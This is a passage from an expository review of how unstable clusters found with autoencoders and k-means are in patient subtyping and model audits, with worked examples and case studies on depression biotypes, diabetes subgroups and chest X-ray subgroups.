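Runs A and B disagree about a pair of patients when exactly one of the two has changed group. This is true of 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%, of pairs, so R is 0.76. Run A's two groups are equal in size, so a random second grouping would agree with it on half of all pairs, and E is 0.50. The adjusted Rand index is then (0.76 − 0.50)/0.50, or about 0.52. So, at least with two groups, a score that looks like half-agreement can mean that 86% of patients stayed in the same group.

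### Where the differences come from

Run A and run B differ in the autoencoder's random initial weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so different initial weights can lead to different latent spaces.

The groups can also change if the auditor keeps the scale x but draws a new sample of n patients. At a fixed border, chance moves the midpoint of the two group averages with a standard deviation of 0.14/√n. The border then moves to the new midpoint, and each move of the border shifts the midpoint by a further half of that move, so the border's total movement has a standard deviation of about 0.29/√n. With 1,000 patients in each sample, about 1% would fall on different sides of the two borders, for an adjusted Rand index of about 0.96. Agreement can be lower on real data. *Typical Healthcare Pathways as a Basis for Admixture Modeling of Patient Trajectories* (2026), which did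 not use an autoencoder, derived patient clusters from 20 different training samples and assigned the same 995 patients to clusters each time. The median index between samples was 0.81, and it fell to 0.67 when the researchers lowered one threshold in the method.

The choice of inputs and their scaling can hide a performance gap. If each patient also has a second measurement y, spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unrelated to severity or to the model's errors, 2-means has two equally good solutions. Splitting the patients across x gives an error gap of 10 points, while splitting them across y gives none. If the analyst records y in units that double its range, 2-means splits across y and the audit finds no gap. In hospital records, the inputs also reflect how staff collected them. In a review of patient clustering, Long (2026) warns that the source of claims and health records can shape clusters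 in ways that look like clinical differences.

Changing the number of clusters changes both the borders and the gap, even though the audited model stays the same. On the severity scale, 3-means cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, so patients just on either side of run A's border are now in the same group. The gap between the best and worst of K groups is 0.20 × (1 − 1/K), which is 10 percentage points for two groups, 13 for three and nearly 20 for 50 groups.

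Finally, the clustering algorithm may stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. This can't happen in run A or run B, where the equation for the border has only one solution between 0 and 1. It happens easily when there are more centres than clumps. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) describes an example with two well-separated clumps and three centres, where about half the runs split the first clump and half split the second. Many k-means programs run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result, which reduces this variation.

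Runs can still disagree substantially. In *Deep learning-based stratification of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder from real-world data*, Cobuccio, Pielies Avellí and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to compress Danish registry data on 11,046 patients and an equal number of controls, then ran k-means 100 times on the same latent space. The median adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.46, compared with 0.56 for a latent space trained on the patients alone.

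Gaussian mixture models have the same weakness, and more clusters make it worse. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) fitted mixtures of 5 to 60 clusters to learned representations of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. As the number of clusters grew, the result became extremely sensitive to the starting point, even on the same data. Above 25 clusters, retraining the network while keeping the mixture's starting seed fixed changed the groupings even more than changing the seed did. This study clustered neurons rather than patients, but the UK Biobank audit likewise fitted a mixture to a learned representation, using 50 clusters.

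### Why the training loss cannot choose between the runs

x and x² can have exactly the same reconstruction loss, so an analyst cannot always choose between the two runs by keeping the one with the lower loss. A larger sample of patients would not distinguish them either.

Write r for a patient's record, f for the encoder and g for the decoder, so that the reconstruction is g(f(r)). Take any invertible map h of the latent space. Now build a second autoencoder whose encoder applies f and then h, and whose decoder applies h⁻¹ and then g. Its reconstruction is

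g(h⁻¹(h(f(r)))) = g(f(r))

which is the original one for every patient. The two autoencoders have identical losses on any data whatever. Statisticians call such a latent space non-identifiable, because the data do not determine its coordinates. In the example, h squares a number and h⁻¹ takes the square root.

If h is linear, meaning that it only rotates, stretches or tilts the space, it doesn't change the groups found by a Gaussian mixture model with freely shaped clouds. The clouds' centres and widths transform along with the points, so each patient keeps the same probability of belonging to each cloud. k-means relies on plain distances, so a rotation doesn't change its groups but a stretch can. A nonlinear h bends a bell-shaped cloud into some other shape. The model can then no longer use the mixture that fitted best before, and the new best fit generally divides the patients differently.

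The argument depends on the networks being flexible enough to learn h and its inverse. In practice, a network's design and training procedure make some latent spaces more likely than others, so retrained autoencoders may differ less than the algebra allows.

Many medical studies use a variational autoencoder, which adds a second term to the loss that pushes the patients' points towards a chosen distribution, usually a round, bell-shaped cloud. If the latent space has one dimension and the points match that distribution exactly, only one continuous arrangement of the patients and its mirror image are possible, so x and x² could not both match it.

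With two or more dimensions, that solution fails. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered data generated by several independent factors z₁, …, z_d. A disentangled representation would give each factor its own coordinate. They proved that, whenever d is at least two, there are infinitely many invertible maps T with two properties. The transformed factors T(z) have exactly the same distribution as z, and every coordinate of T(z) depends on every factor:

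∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

The same records would occur with the same frequencies whether z or T(z) generated the patients. A method that uses only the records therefore cannot tell which one did, even with infinitely many patients. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following a standard bell curve. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent and follow standard bell curves, but each combines both factors. This rotation preserves distances, so clustering by distance would still return the same groups. The groups can change if T instead turns each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The overall distribution stays the same, but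 patients who were on the same side can end up on opposite sides.

Carruthers and colleagues suggested that better-disentangled representations would give more consistent subpopulations. The theorem does not rule this out, but the disentangling would have to rely on something besides unlabelled records, such as assumptions built into the model or labels for some of the factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem covers arbitrary data and does not account for structure that real data may have. Some models may therefore converge on the true factors in practice.

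Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors, such as shape and position, were known. They used six methods and 50 random seeds for each configuration. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true factors, and nobody has a list of those for patient records.

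### What happens when researchers retrain the autoencoder on patients

The most detailed recent measurement comes from a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Salman, Javvadi and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*, took 35 variables for 13,967 patients of one Boston hospital, compressed them to ten numbers and used k-means to form six groups. They then repeated the procedure many times, changing different parts of it:

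| What the researchers changed | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Reran k-means on 80% of patients, same autoencoder | 0.954 |
| Retrained the autoencoder from new initial weights only | 0.400 |
| Retrained the autoencoder on 80% of patients | 0.406 |
| Retrained it without three variables on hospital use | 0.438 |
| Retrained it on data from a single admission | 0.148 |
| Ran the whole procedure on shuffled data | 0.199 |

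The first row shows the kind of check that many studies report, and by that measure the groups are almost perfectly stable. In the second row, agreement falls by more than half, even though the patients and variables are the same. Drawing a new sample of patients as well makes no visible difference. Most of the instability in this study therefore came from the autoencoder, which the usual check holds fixed. *Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering* (2025), a study of 146 kidney tumours, used that narrower check, running k-means with 20 seeds on a single set of latent codes.

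For the last row, the researchers shuffled each variable separately among the patients, which destroys every relation between variables, and the reruns still agreed at 0.199. One likely reason is that a yes/no variable, such as a warfarin prescription, still divides patients into two sets after shuffling, and the procedure can find that division again. The agreement of 0.406 should therefore be compared with 0.199 rather than zero. It is evidence of some real structure, but weaker evidence than it first seems.

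The choice of variables affected which groups appeared. One of the six, "High AF Chronicity", consisted largely of patients with many recorded admissions for the condition over a long period. When the team removed the variables on hospital use and repeated admissions, these patients were spread across four clusters, and a group with obesity and sleep apnoea appeared instead.

As on the severity scale, the groups still differed in mortality even though their members changed between runs. In the original run, mortality ranged from 11.1% to 48.1% across groups, a spread of 37 points. The spread was never below 18.8 points in 100 full reruns and never above 4.4 points in shuffled data. The order of the groups was less stable, and only 16% of reruns reproduced the full ranking. The group with the lowest mortality kept its place in 88% of reruns, but the group with the highest did so in only 36%,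 partly because another group had nearly the same mortality (47.5%) and small changes could swap the two.

These percentages measure deaths, not the errors of an audited model. They are also not comparable risks, because the hospital observed some groups for far longer than others. But an audit would face the same difficulty. Retraining may again show that some kinds of patient fare much worse than others, but put different patients in the worst group. Salman and colleagues conclude that their groups lie along overlapping continua.

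The individual features inside a learned representation can also change between runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) extracted such features from a model trained on patients' medical histories, and only 21% of them reappeared across three random seeds. The paper advises against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem. *Deep learning-based physiological risk stratification in night-shift hospital workers* compared groupings from several seeds, then fixed the seed at 42 for its reported results. A fixed seed lets a second team repeat the calculation exactly, which helps in finding mistakes. But in the severity example, it would only ensure that every team got the same run, whether A or B.

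### What a stable clustering does and does not prove

von Luxburg sets out the general recipe for a stability test. The analyst makes many altered copies of the data, for instance by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise, and clusters each copy into K groups. The average disagreement between the resulting groupings is the instability for that K. The analyst repeats this for several values of K and keeps the most stable. The alterations need some care, because strong ones destroy the structure and weak ones make any grouping look stable. Instability also tends to rise with K in data without any clusters, so a fair test has to compare each K with its own baseline.

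The k-means method looks for the grouping with the smallest average squared distance between patients and their group's centre. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that if exactly one grouping achieves this minimum, an algorithm that finds it becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows, whether or not the groups are real. An algorithm forced to make arbitrary cuts will therefore often make the same ones each time, although the test relies on them changing.

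Their first example is the severity scale, with points spread evenly from 0 to 1. For every K, the single best solution is K intervals of equal length, so k-means is stable for every K. With a large enough sample, run A would pass any such stability test, and so would run B, because x² also has a single best cut. Each run would look almost perfectly reproducible by itself, but agreement between the two would still be only 0.52. Salman and colleagues found the same pattern in their patients, where agreement was 0.954 within one latent space and about 0.40 between latent spaces.

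Instability doesn't prove that groups are absent either. In another of their examples, points fill the stretches from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. If the analyst runs 3-means, which looks for three clusters, splitting the left stretch is exactly as good as splitting the right one, so the result changes from sample to sample. If a tiny share of the points is moved from left to right, splitting the right stretch becomes slightly better and the result becomes stable, even though the gap between the stretches is the same as before.

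In the later overview, von Luxburg is more hopeful. The theorem describes an ideal algorithm that always finds the best solution. In practice, k-means gets stuck in local optima, and too many clusters create more of them. Instability can therefore reveal that K is too large, but only if the data contain a few compact, well-separated clumps. The argument also assumes that the true number of clusters and K are both closer to ten than 100, so it is little help in deciding whether a cohort contains 50 groups.

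Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that the number of patients close to the borders between groups limits how unstable a clustering can be. If few patients are near a border, few can change groups when it shifts slightly. They also give examples of stable clusterings with many patients near the borders, so an auditor cannot infer from a stable result that the borders run through empty regions.

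The silhouette score doesn't close this loophole, since an evenly filled line cut in the middle still scores about 0.63. For a patient in the milder half of run A, the average distance to the other members is a(x) = x² + (0.5 − x)², and the average distance to the severe half is b(x) = 0.75 − x. Since b is never smaller than a, the patient's score is 1 − a/b. At the mild end it is 0.67, it reaches 0.75 at x = 0.25, and it drops to zero at the border. The average over the half is

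2 ∫₀^0.5 [1 − a(x)/b(x)] dx = 2 − (5/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.63

and the severe half gives the same by symmetry. The same calculation on run B's own numbers gives about 0.67. An analyst who kept the run with the higher score would choose run B, although it only stretches the scale differently. The score in the atrial fibrillation study was 0.14, far below what an evenly filled line can produce.

### Consensus clustering

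Consensus clustering combines repeated runs into one result. The analyst clusters many subsamples of the patients and records, for each pair, how often the two were in the same cluster in the runs that included both. These rates form a table with a row and a column for every patient. Analysts usually draw the table as a heat map, sorted so that patients who often cluster together are adjacent. Clear square blocks then look like evidence of separate groups.

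On the severity scale, the heat map would show two sharp blocks even though the population has no division in it. With samples of 1,000 patients, run A's border stays between about 0.48 and 0.52 in 95% of cases. In more than nine pairs in ten, both patients lie outside that strip, and the rate at which they are grouped together is close to 0 or 1. Consensus clustering therefore has the same limits as any stability test. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by adding a comparison with simulated reference data, and Cobuccio and colleagues used that comparison to choose ten groups of patients.

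Consensus rates are better for finding the patients whose group depends on the run, provided the runs include retrained autoencoders. If an auditor pools equal numbers of type A and type B runs, patients below 0.50 are always grouped together, as are those above 0.64. Patients in between are grouped with each side half the time. The auditor could report the gap between these two consistent groups, 11.4 percentage points (21.4% minus 10.0%), and list the remaining patients as undecided. In the atrial fibrillation study, 4% of patient pairs had consensus rates between 0.1 and 0.9 when only k-means was rerun, compared with 35% when the autoencoder was retrained.

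Newer methods emphasize such checks. *ERICA* (Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani, 2026) presents a procedure that tests whether clusters reappear over repeated runs and identifies patients whose assignments are unstable. Applied to three breast cancer datasets, the procedure revealed cases where the clusters were not reproducible.

### How two-dimensional plots can exaggerate separation

Most latent spaces have more than two dimensions, so researchers flatten them for display, usually with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods put much more weight on keeping near neighbours together than on preserving larger distances. t-SNE converts the distances from each patient to the others into probabilities of being a neighbour, adjusting the scale so that each patient has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on a plane to match those probabilities. UMAP links each patient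 to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes other points apart.

As a result, readers can't judge the width of a gap in the data from its width on the plot. Where patients happen to be slightly sparser, fewer links cross the region, and the repulsion between unlinked points can open a visible gap. The local rescaling also makes dense and sparse regions look more alike than they are. Colour can also suggest separate groups. If an analyst cuts a continuum into six pieces and colours each one differently, readers see six groups even where the points run together.

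The distortion matters more when the analyst clusters the plot itself, because the groups then depend on the plotting method. *One note in three* (2026), an evaluation of AI scribes (software that drafts clinical notes), clustered a UMAP plot of written findings about the notes. Three UMAP seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with a mean adjusted Rand index of 0.73. Across 24 combinations of settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54. A group of 111 findings about allergies and medication stayed whole in only one of the 24 and split in the others. Ruffle and colleagues also drew their brain-tumour regions on a UMAP plane, so those regions may also depend on the plotting method.

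## Patient subtypes put to the test in depression and diabetes

Outside teams have tested two sets of data-driven patient groups unusually thoroughly. One divides depression into four subtypes using brain scans, and the other divides adult-onset diabetes into five using blood tests and other clinical measurements. Both were meant to improve diagnosis and treatment, not to audit a machine-learning model, but they involve the same clustering problem and the same need to check whether other researchers would find the groups. The depression subtypes have not held up well. The diabetes clusters have often reappeared, but this is weaker evidence of separate diseases than it seems.

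### Four subtypes of depression

A diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) looked for subtypes in brain activity rather than symptoms. They used functional MRI to record activity in 258 brain regions while patients rested, and calculated how closely the activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. This gave about 33,000 connectivity measurements per patient. They searched for clusters among 220 patients from two sites, all of whom had failed to improve on at least two antidepressants.

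Clustering all these measurements directly might have sorted patients by age, sex or brain size, because such differences can overshadow those related to depression, as *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* explains. Drysdale and colleagues therefore kept only the connections that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms on a clinical rating scale, and then applied canonical correlation analysis. This method takes two tables of data on the same patients, here connectivity X and symptoms Y, and looks for the weights a and b that make two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

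ρ = max corr(Xa, Yb)

The sum Xa gives each patient a connectivity score. A second pair of weights gives another score, uncorrelated with the first. The two scores place each patient on a plane, as in the UK Biobank audit, but the researchers built this plane to reflect symptoms rather than to reconstruct the input. One score tracked loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the other tracked anxiety and insomnia.

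The team divided the plane by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each patient in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. They chose four groups, each with 20% to 34% of the patients, because four gave the highest ratio of variation between groups to variation within them and left enough patients in each group to study.

The subtypes seemed clinically useful. Among 124 patients who received magnetic stimulation of the front of the brain, symptoms fell by more than a quarter in 33 of 40 patients with the first subtype and 25 of 41 with the third, but in only 4 of 16 with the second and 8 of 27 with the fourth. When 50 patients were scanned again four to six weeks later, 90% received the same subtype. This is evidence that a patient's scans are consistent, but it doesn't test the groups themselves, because the researchers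 reused their trained classifiers instead of building a new map.

The team also tested its classifiers on 125 other patients and 352 healthy people. The classifiers correctly identified 86.2% of them as depressed or healthy. Classifiers could do this well even if the boundaries between the four subtypes were arbitrary.

### Repeating the procedure on Dutch patients

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues followed the same procedure with 187 patients in the Netherlands, of whom 63 had depression, 47 had an anxiety disorder and 77 had both. From 37,675 connections, they kept the 150 that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms. This preserved the original study's ratio of measurements to patients.

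The two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, higher than in the original study, but the weights behind them did not carry over to new patients. To test this, the researchers divided the patients into ten parts, selected the connections and calculated the weights on nine of them, and applied those weights to the tenth, repeating the process for each part. The average correlations in the held-out patients were 0.07 and −0.07.

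Most of the difference arises because the analysis has almost as many weights to adjust as patients to fit. If we fit one symptom in 187 patients with a weighted sum of 150 columns of random numbers, the expected squared correlation is 150/186, which gives a correlation of about 0.90. Canonical correlation analysis can produce an even higher correlation because it also adjusts the weights of the 17 symptoms. Choosing the 150 most promising connections out of tens of thousands raises the correlation further.

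To measure this effect, Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptom scores among the patients 1,999 times to break any real link with brain connectivity, and repeated both the selection and the analysis each time. Correlations as high as the real ones were common in the shuffled data (p = 0.64 for the first correlation and 0.99 for the second). The standard significance formula, which Drysdale and colleagues had relied on, gave p < 0.0001 on the same data because it does not account for how the 150 connections were chosen.

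The map was also unstable. The Dutch team reran the procedure 187 times, leaving out a different patient each time, and found that removing a single patient could greatly change the weights and alter the clusters. The original study had checked stability only for the last step, after the researchers had selected the connections and calculated the scores. The usual check on autoencoder clusters also covers only the last step.

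### Comparing the clusters with data that have none

Hierarchical clustering returns groups whatever the data look like, so Dinga and colleagues also tested whether their patients formed clusters at all. They used the silhouette score and the Calinski-Harabasz index, the ratio on which the original team had partly based its choice of four groups. For n patients in K groups it is

CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (n − K)]

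where B is the sum of squared distances from the group centres to the overall centre, counted once for each patient, and W is the sum of squared distances from patients to their own group's centre. A high value means compact groups that lie far apart. But the formula has no threshold above which clusters are real, and some number of groups will always have the highest value. The researchers therefore worked out what values to expect when there are no clusters:

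1. They took the two connectivity scores of the 187 real patients and calculated their covariance, which describes the width and tilt of the cloud of points.
2. They drew 187 artificial patients at random from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance.
3. They ran the same hierarchical clustering on the artificial patients and recorded the best value of each index.
4. They repeated the second and third steps many times, to see how widely the values range in data without clusters.
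5. They compared the real values with this range. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that score at least as high as the real one.

The real patients scored best with three groups, not four, with a Calinski-Harabasz index of 109 and a silhouette score of 0.34. The p-values were 0.45 and 0.19, so data from a single cloud often score as well as these patients did. (The paper's Methods section defines the p-value as the share of artificial scores below the real one, which looks like a slip. The conclusion would be the same, since the real scores lie well inside the artificial range either way.)

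This test is better at exposing weak evidence for groups than at proving that they exist. In the worked example's severity scale, with patients spread evenly from mild to severe, cutting the scale in half gives a variance of 1/16 between the halves and 1/48 within them, a ratio of 3. Cutting a bell curve in the middle gives a ratio of 1.75. With 187 patients, the evenly spread data would have an index of about 555, against about 324 for the bell curve, and would probably pass the test easily despite having no clusters. A low p-value can therefore simply mean that the data do not follow a bell curve.

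A high p-value does not prove that clusters are absent either, since 187 patients may be too few to reveal overlapping groups. Quality indices can also miss real structure. *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (2026) presents a method that recovered four stages of stem-cell development, which the groupings that scored best on such indices had merged. Dinga and colleagues therefore claim only that the evidence was insufficient to conclude that depression has distinct subtypes. They add that the original study's own plot looked more like a continuum than four groups.

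### The original team's reply

Several members of the original team responded to a preprint of the Dutch study in *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018). They split the 220 original patients at random 1,000 times, each time using 90% to calculate the weights and 10% to test them. They also tried a regularised version of the method, which penalises large weights to make it harder to fit chance patterns. The table shows their median results for the first pair of scores beside the Dutch average.

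| Patients and method | Connections kept | Correlation in held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch patients, standard method | 150 | 0.07 |
| Original patients, standard method | 20 | 0.56 |
| Original patients, standard method | 190 | about 0.1 |
| Original patients, regularised method | 160 | 0.74 |

The reply is good evidence that brain connectivity and symptoms were related in the original patients. The 0.74 figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers picked the settings that did best on the held-out patients, and they acknowledge that a strict test of prediction would need another dataset. But the reply also confirms much of the criticism. The original study kept roughly 180 connections and used the standard method, a combination that generalizes poorly even to held-out patients from the original sample.

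Grosenick and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of patients. All their own patients were in an active episode of treatment-resistant depression, whereas 30% of the Dutch patients were not depressed when scanned. To test this explanation, they assembled a more mixed sample of 184 people and processed the scans as the Dutch team had. In that sample, 10 of 16 symptoms had more correlations with connectivity than expected by chance, compared with 14 of 16 in the original patients, and the effects were smaller. Grosenick and colleagues also criticize the Dutch team for not correcting for differences between scanners, although the published version of the Dutch study describes such a correction. Dinga and colleagues accept that their study was not an exact replication, so differences between the samples could explain why they did not find the same relationship.

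The reply did not test whether the patients form clusters. The researchers showed that the scores can predict symptoms in new patients and then referred back to the four groups, but scores can predict symptoms even if patients don't fall into distinct types. Dinga and colleagues argue that the two scores might be useful by themselves, and that using them to divide patients into four groups makes treatment predictions worse. For example, a patient just inside one subtype might have a predicted response rate of 80%, while a nearly identical patient just outside it has a predicted rate of 20%.

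In the original study, a classifier predicted the response to magnetic stimulation with 78.3% accuracy from connectivity alone, and 89.6% when the researchers added each patient's subtype. This seems to favour the subtypes, but the researchers did not try adding the two continuous scores instead. The subtype may have helped only because it carried a rough version of those scores.

Later searches have produced different numbers of subtypes. *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2018) reports three among 67 depressed patients, based on questionnaires and biological markers as well as scans. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network reports that a study from Beijing found two among 1,148 patients. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*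 describes six and advises caution until others have investigated them further. Patients in some of these six responded differently to particular treatments. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three subtypes in each of two datasets, which is stronger evidence than a result from a single sample.

These studies used different measurements and methods, so their counts do not strictly contradict one another. The same population can be divided by anxiety or by attention, just as the UK Biobank participants could be divided by sex or by age. But none of these studies recovered the original four groups, and a psychiatrist assigning a patient to a subtype would have to choose between incompatible schemes.

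### Five clusters of adult-onset diabetes

The diabetes clusters come from simpler data. In 2018, Ahlqvist and colleagues analysed 8,980 newly diagnosed patients in southern Sweden. According to *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, they clustered the patients on six variables: age at diagnosis, body-mass index, HbA1c, an antibody found in autoimmune diabetes, and estimates of how much insulin the body produces and how strongly it resists insulin's effects. They used k-means, analysed men and women separately, and named the five resulting groups severe autoimmune, severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes.

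The groups here are based on six clinical measurements rather than a learned representation. This avoids the largest source of instability in the atrial fibrillation study, where retraining the autoencoder rearranged the groups. A second hospital can measure the same variables and try to reproduce the groups.

A single blood test for the antibody identifies the autoimmune group without clustering. The other four groups depend on borders drawn through measurements that vary continuously, such as weight and age.

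Many teams have looked for the five groups in other patients. *The Identification of Diabetes Mellitus Subtypes Applying Cluster Analysis Techniques* (Sarría-Santamera, Orazumbekova and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 clustering studies and found that five had identified the same five groups. That is a much better record than the depression subtypes have, although most of the studies still reached a different result.

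The same groups can also differ greatly in size between populations. *Factors Associated with Risk of Diabetic Complications in Novel Cluster-Based Diabetes Subgroups* found five groups in 1,520 Japanese patients, and the insulin-resistant group had the highest risk of diabetic kidney disease. *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes* reproduced the five groups in 541 Ghanaians. However, 73% of these patients fell into the obesity-related group and only 5% into the insulin-resistant one, so the classification gives a doctor little help in telling most of them apart.

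Clustering other cohorts gave different groups. *Clinical characteristics and complication risks in data‐driven clusters* reports four among 6,369 newly diagnosed patients in China. One combined obesity with insulin resistance, which the Swedish clusters had separated. Another, with 29.5% of the patients, had reduced insulin secretion but a risk burden no greater than that of prediabetes.

*Clinical variable-based cluster analysis identifies novel subgroups with a distinct genetic signature* found three groups among 687 Chinese, Malay and Indian patients. The researchers chose the number of clusters by a vote across 26 quality indices, then resampled the patients 5,000 times to test whether the groups persisted. They measured persistence with the Jaccard index, the number of patients in both versions of a group divided by the number in either version. The index averaged above 0.86 for all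 three groups, so the clustering was stable by the usual standards. It still did not match the Swedish clustering, and resampling one cohort cannot show whether another will contain the same groups.

### Clusters that reappear without being separate

*Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes* recovered the Swedish clusters in trial data from patients with diabetes and established cardiovascular disease. The researchers attributed the consistent result to known correlations between the variables. Obesity and insulin resistance tend to go together, for example, so the patients form an elongated cloud when plotted. k-means will tend to cut such a cloud across its length in any cohort with that correlation, even if the cloud has no gap. The clusters were no better than conventional risk scores at predicting further cardiovascular events or worsening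 kidney disease.

Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, made the most direct comparison between clusters and simple measurements. They applied the Swedish method to 4,351 participants in ADOPT, a trial of diabetes drugs, and obtained the five clusters. The clusters differed in how quickly blood sugar worsened, how often kidney disease developed and how well patients responded to each drug. The researchers then tried to predict the same outcomes without any clusters. The review *Type 2 Diabetes* summarises the results:

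| Outcome | Alternative to the clusters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening of blood sugar | Age at diagnosis | About as good |
| Time to chronic kidney disease | Kidney function at the start | Better |
| Response to treatment | Sex, age at diagnosis, body-mass index and HbA1c | Better |

The kidney comparison is a little unfair, because kidney function was not among the six variables that define the clusters. But it also shows their main drawback, which is that the same five groups are used for every outcome, while a doctor worried about the kidneys can measure kidney function directly.

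The treatment result is more informative, since three of the four predictors were also used to form the clusters. Grouping patients discarded information that the simple model kept. How much a grouping loses depends on how many measurements it covers. If patients are spread evenly along one scale and an outcome rises steadily along it, cutting the scale into K equal parts retains a share 1 − 1/K² of the variation in the outcome, so four groups retain 94%. If patients are instead spread evenly over a square whose sides are two unrelated measurements, 4-means divides it into four smaller squares. This only cuts each measurement in half, so the groups retain 75% of the variation in an outcome that rises steadily with one of them. With five or six measurements, four or five groups may describe each one quite crudely.

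Dennis and colleagues concluded that doctors would gain more from using specific measurements to predict specific outcomes than from assigning patients to groups. The *Type 2 Diabetes* review calls this approach pragmatic but says recognising subcategories of the disease may have benefits. For instance, a group of patients who share a cause could guide research into new treatments, even if the group predicted outcomes no better than age does. This argument requires the groups to have different causes, and finding the same groups in another cohort does not show that they do.

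A patient's group may also change over time, because body weight, HbA1c and insulin production can change even though age at diagnosis is fixed. In the study with three clusters, average HbA1c was 77 mmol/mol in one group and 52 and 54 in the other two. Successful treatment could lower a first-group patient's HbA1c to the level of the others, so a second clustering might place that patient in a different group even though the underlying disease was the same. Clustering patients at diagnosis, as the Swedish team did, reduces the influence of treatment but does not show how long the label stays accurate. *Trajectories of clinical characteristics, complications and treatment choices in data-driven subgroups* (Li, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) examines how the diabetes subgroups develop over time. Group averages can still hide patients who would change groups, so a hospital that wants to use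 the groups needs to reassign the same patients at later visits and count how many move.

### When the records shape the clusters

Both sets of subtypes came from research data with fairly consistent measurements. Hospital records and insurance claims are harder to cluster because, as Long warns, the source of the data can shape the groups. Long's review (*PLOS Digital Health*, December 2026) adds that clustering may carry existing inequalities into the analysis. For example, a group with few recorded illnesses could consist of healthy people or of people who rarely manage to see a doctor. An auditor who found that a model did badly in such a group would need to know which kind of patient it contained.

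Correcting for the source of the data can also remove real differences between patients. The Dutch depression patients came from four scanning sites, and those at one site had noticeably milder depression than the rest. Dinga and colleagues removed average differences in connectivity between sites so that differences between scanners would not be mistaken for biological ones. As they acknowledge, this also removed any real effect of depression that differed between the sites. Drysdale and colleagues had avoided much of this problem by clustering patients from only two sites, which had the same entry criteria and similar severity. But groups found in such uniform data may be harder to find elsewhere.

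According to Long's review, few clustering studies have changed clinical practice. Possible reasons include the lack of a definitive outcome to check the groups against, results that depend on the choice of method, and groups that are hard to interpret. The review proposes a five-layer framework for validating clusters, an initial reporting standard called the Clustering Reporting and Evaluation Standard (CREST), and a ten-stage workflow for applying both. These are too new for anyone to know whether they will improve published studies.

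Studies of patient subtypes need to report their methods more fully. Dinga and colleagues had to ask the original team for several details missing from the published methods, including how many connections to keep, and the reply later showed that the results depended strongly on that number. *Towards reproducible multimorbidity clustering in electronic health records*, which concerns groups of illnesses that occur together, finds that published clusters disagree widely and attributes this to vague definitions of a cluster. If researchers state whether they claim to have found distinct diseases or only a convenient way to divide patients, readers can judge the groups by the right test.

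## Discovered groups in chest X-rays and skin lesions

An auditor needs to find a group in which a particular model does badly and which somebody else can find again. This is a more modest goal than finding kinds of patient, as the depression and diabetes researchers were trying to do. Most attempts to find such groups by clustering have used medical images, especially chest X-rays. There are large public collections of chest X-rays, and the films often show tubes, cables and markings that a network can use as cues instead of the disease.

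The most detailed of these audits come from Alceu Bissoto, Lisa Koch and colleagues in Bern. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) covers chest X-rays and skin lesions, and a paper by Bissoto and colleagues from October 2026 extends the X-ray work. Both papers report much larger performance gaps between discovered groups than between groups defined by metadata. Much of that difference arises because the team used the audited model's own answers, among other inputs, to form the discovered groups.

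### Chest drains and ECG cables

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used clustering to investigate why chest X-ray classifiers perform differently in men and women. Earlier teams had found this difference even after training on equal numbers of both, and nobody could explain it. Olesen and colleagues clustered X-rays by the classifier's features, separating those with pneumothorax from those without. They then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the true label (0 or 1).

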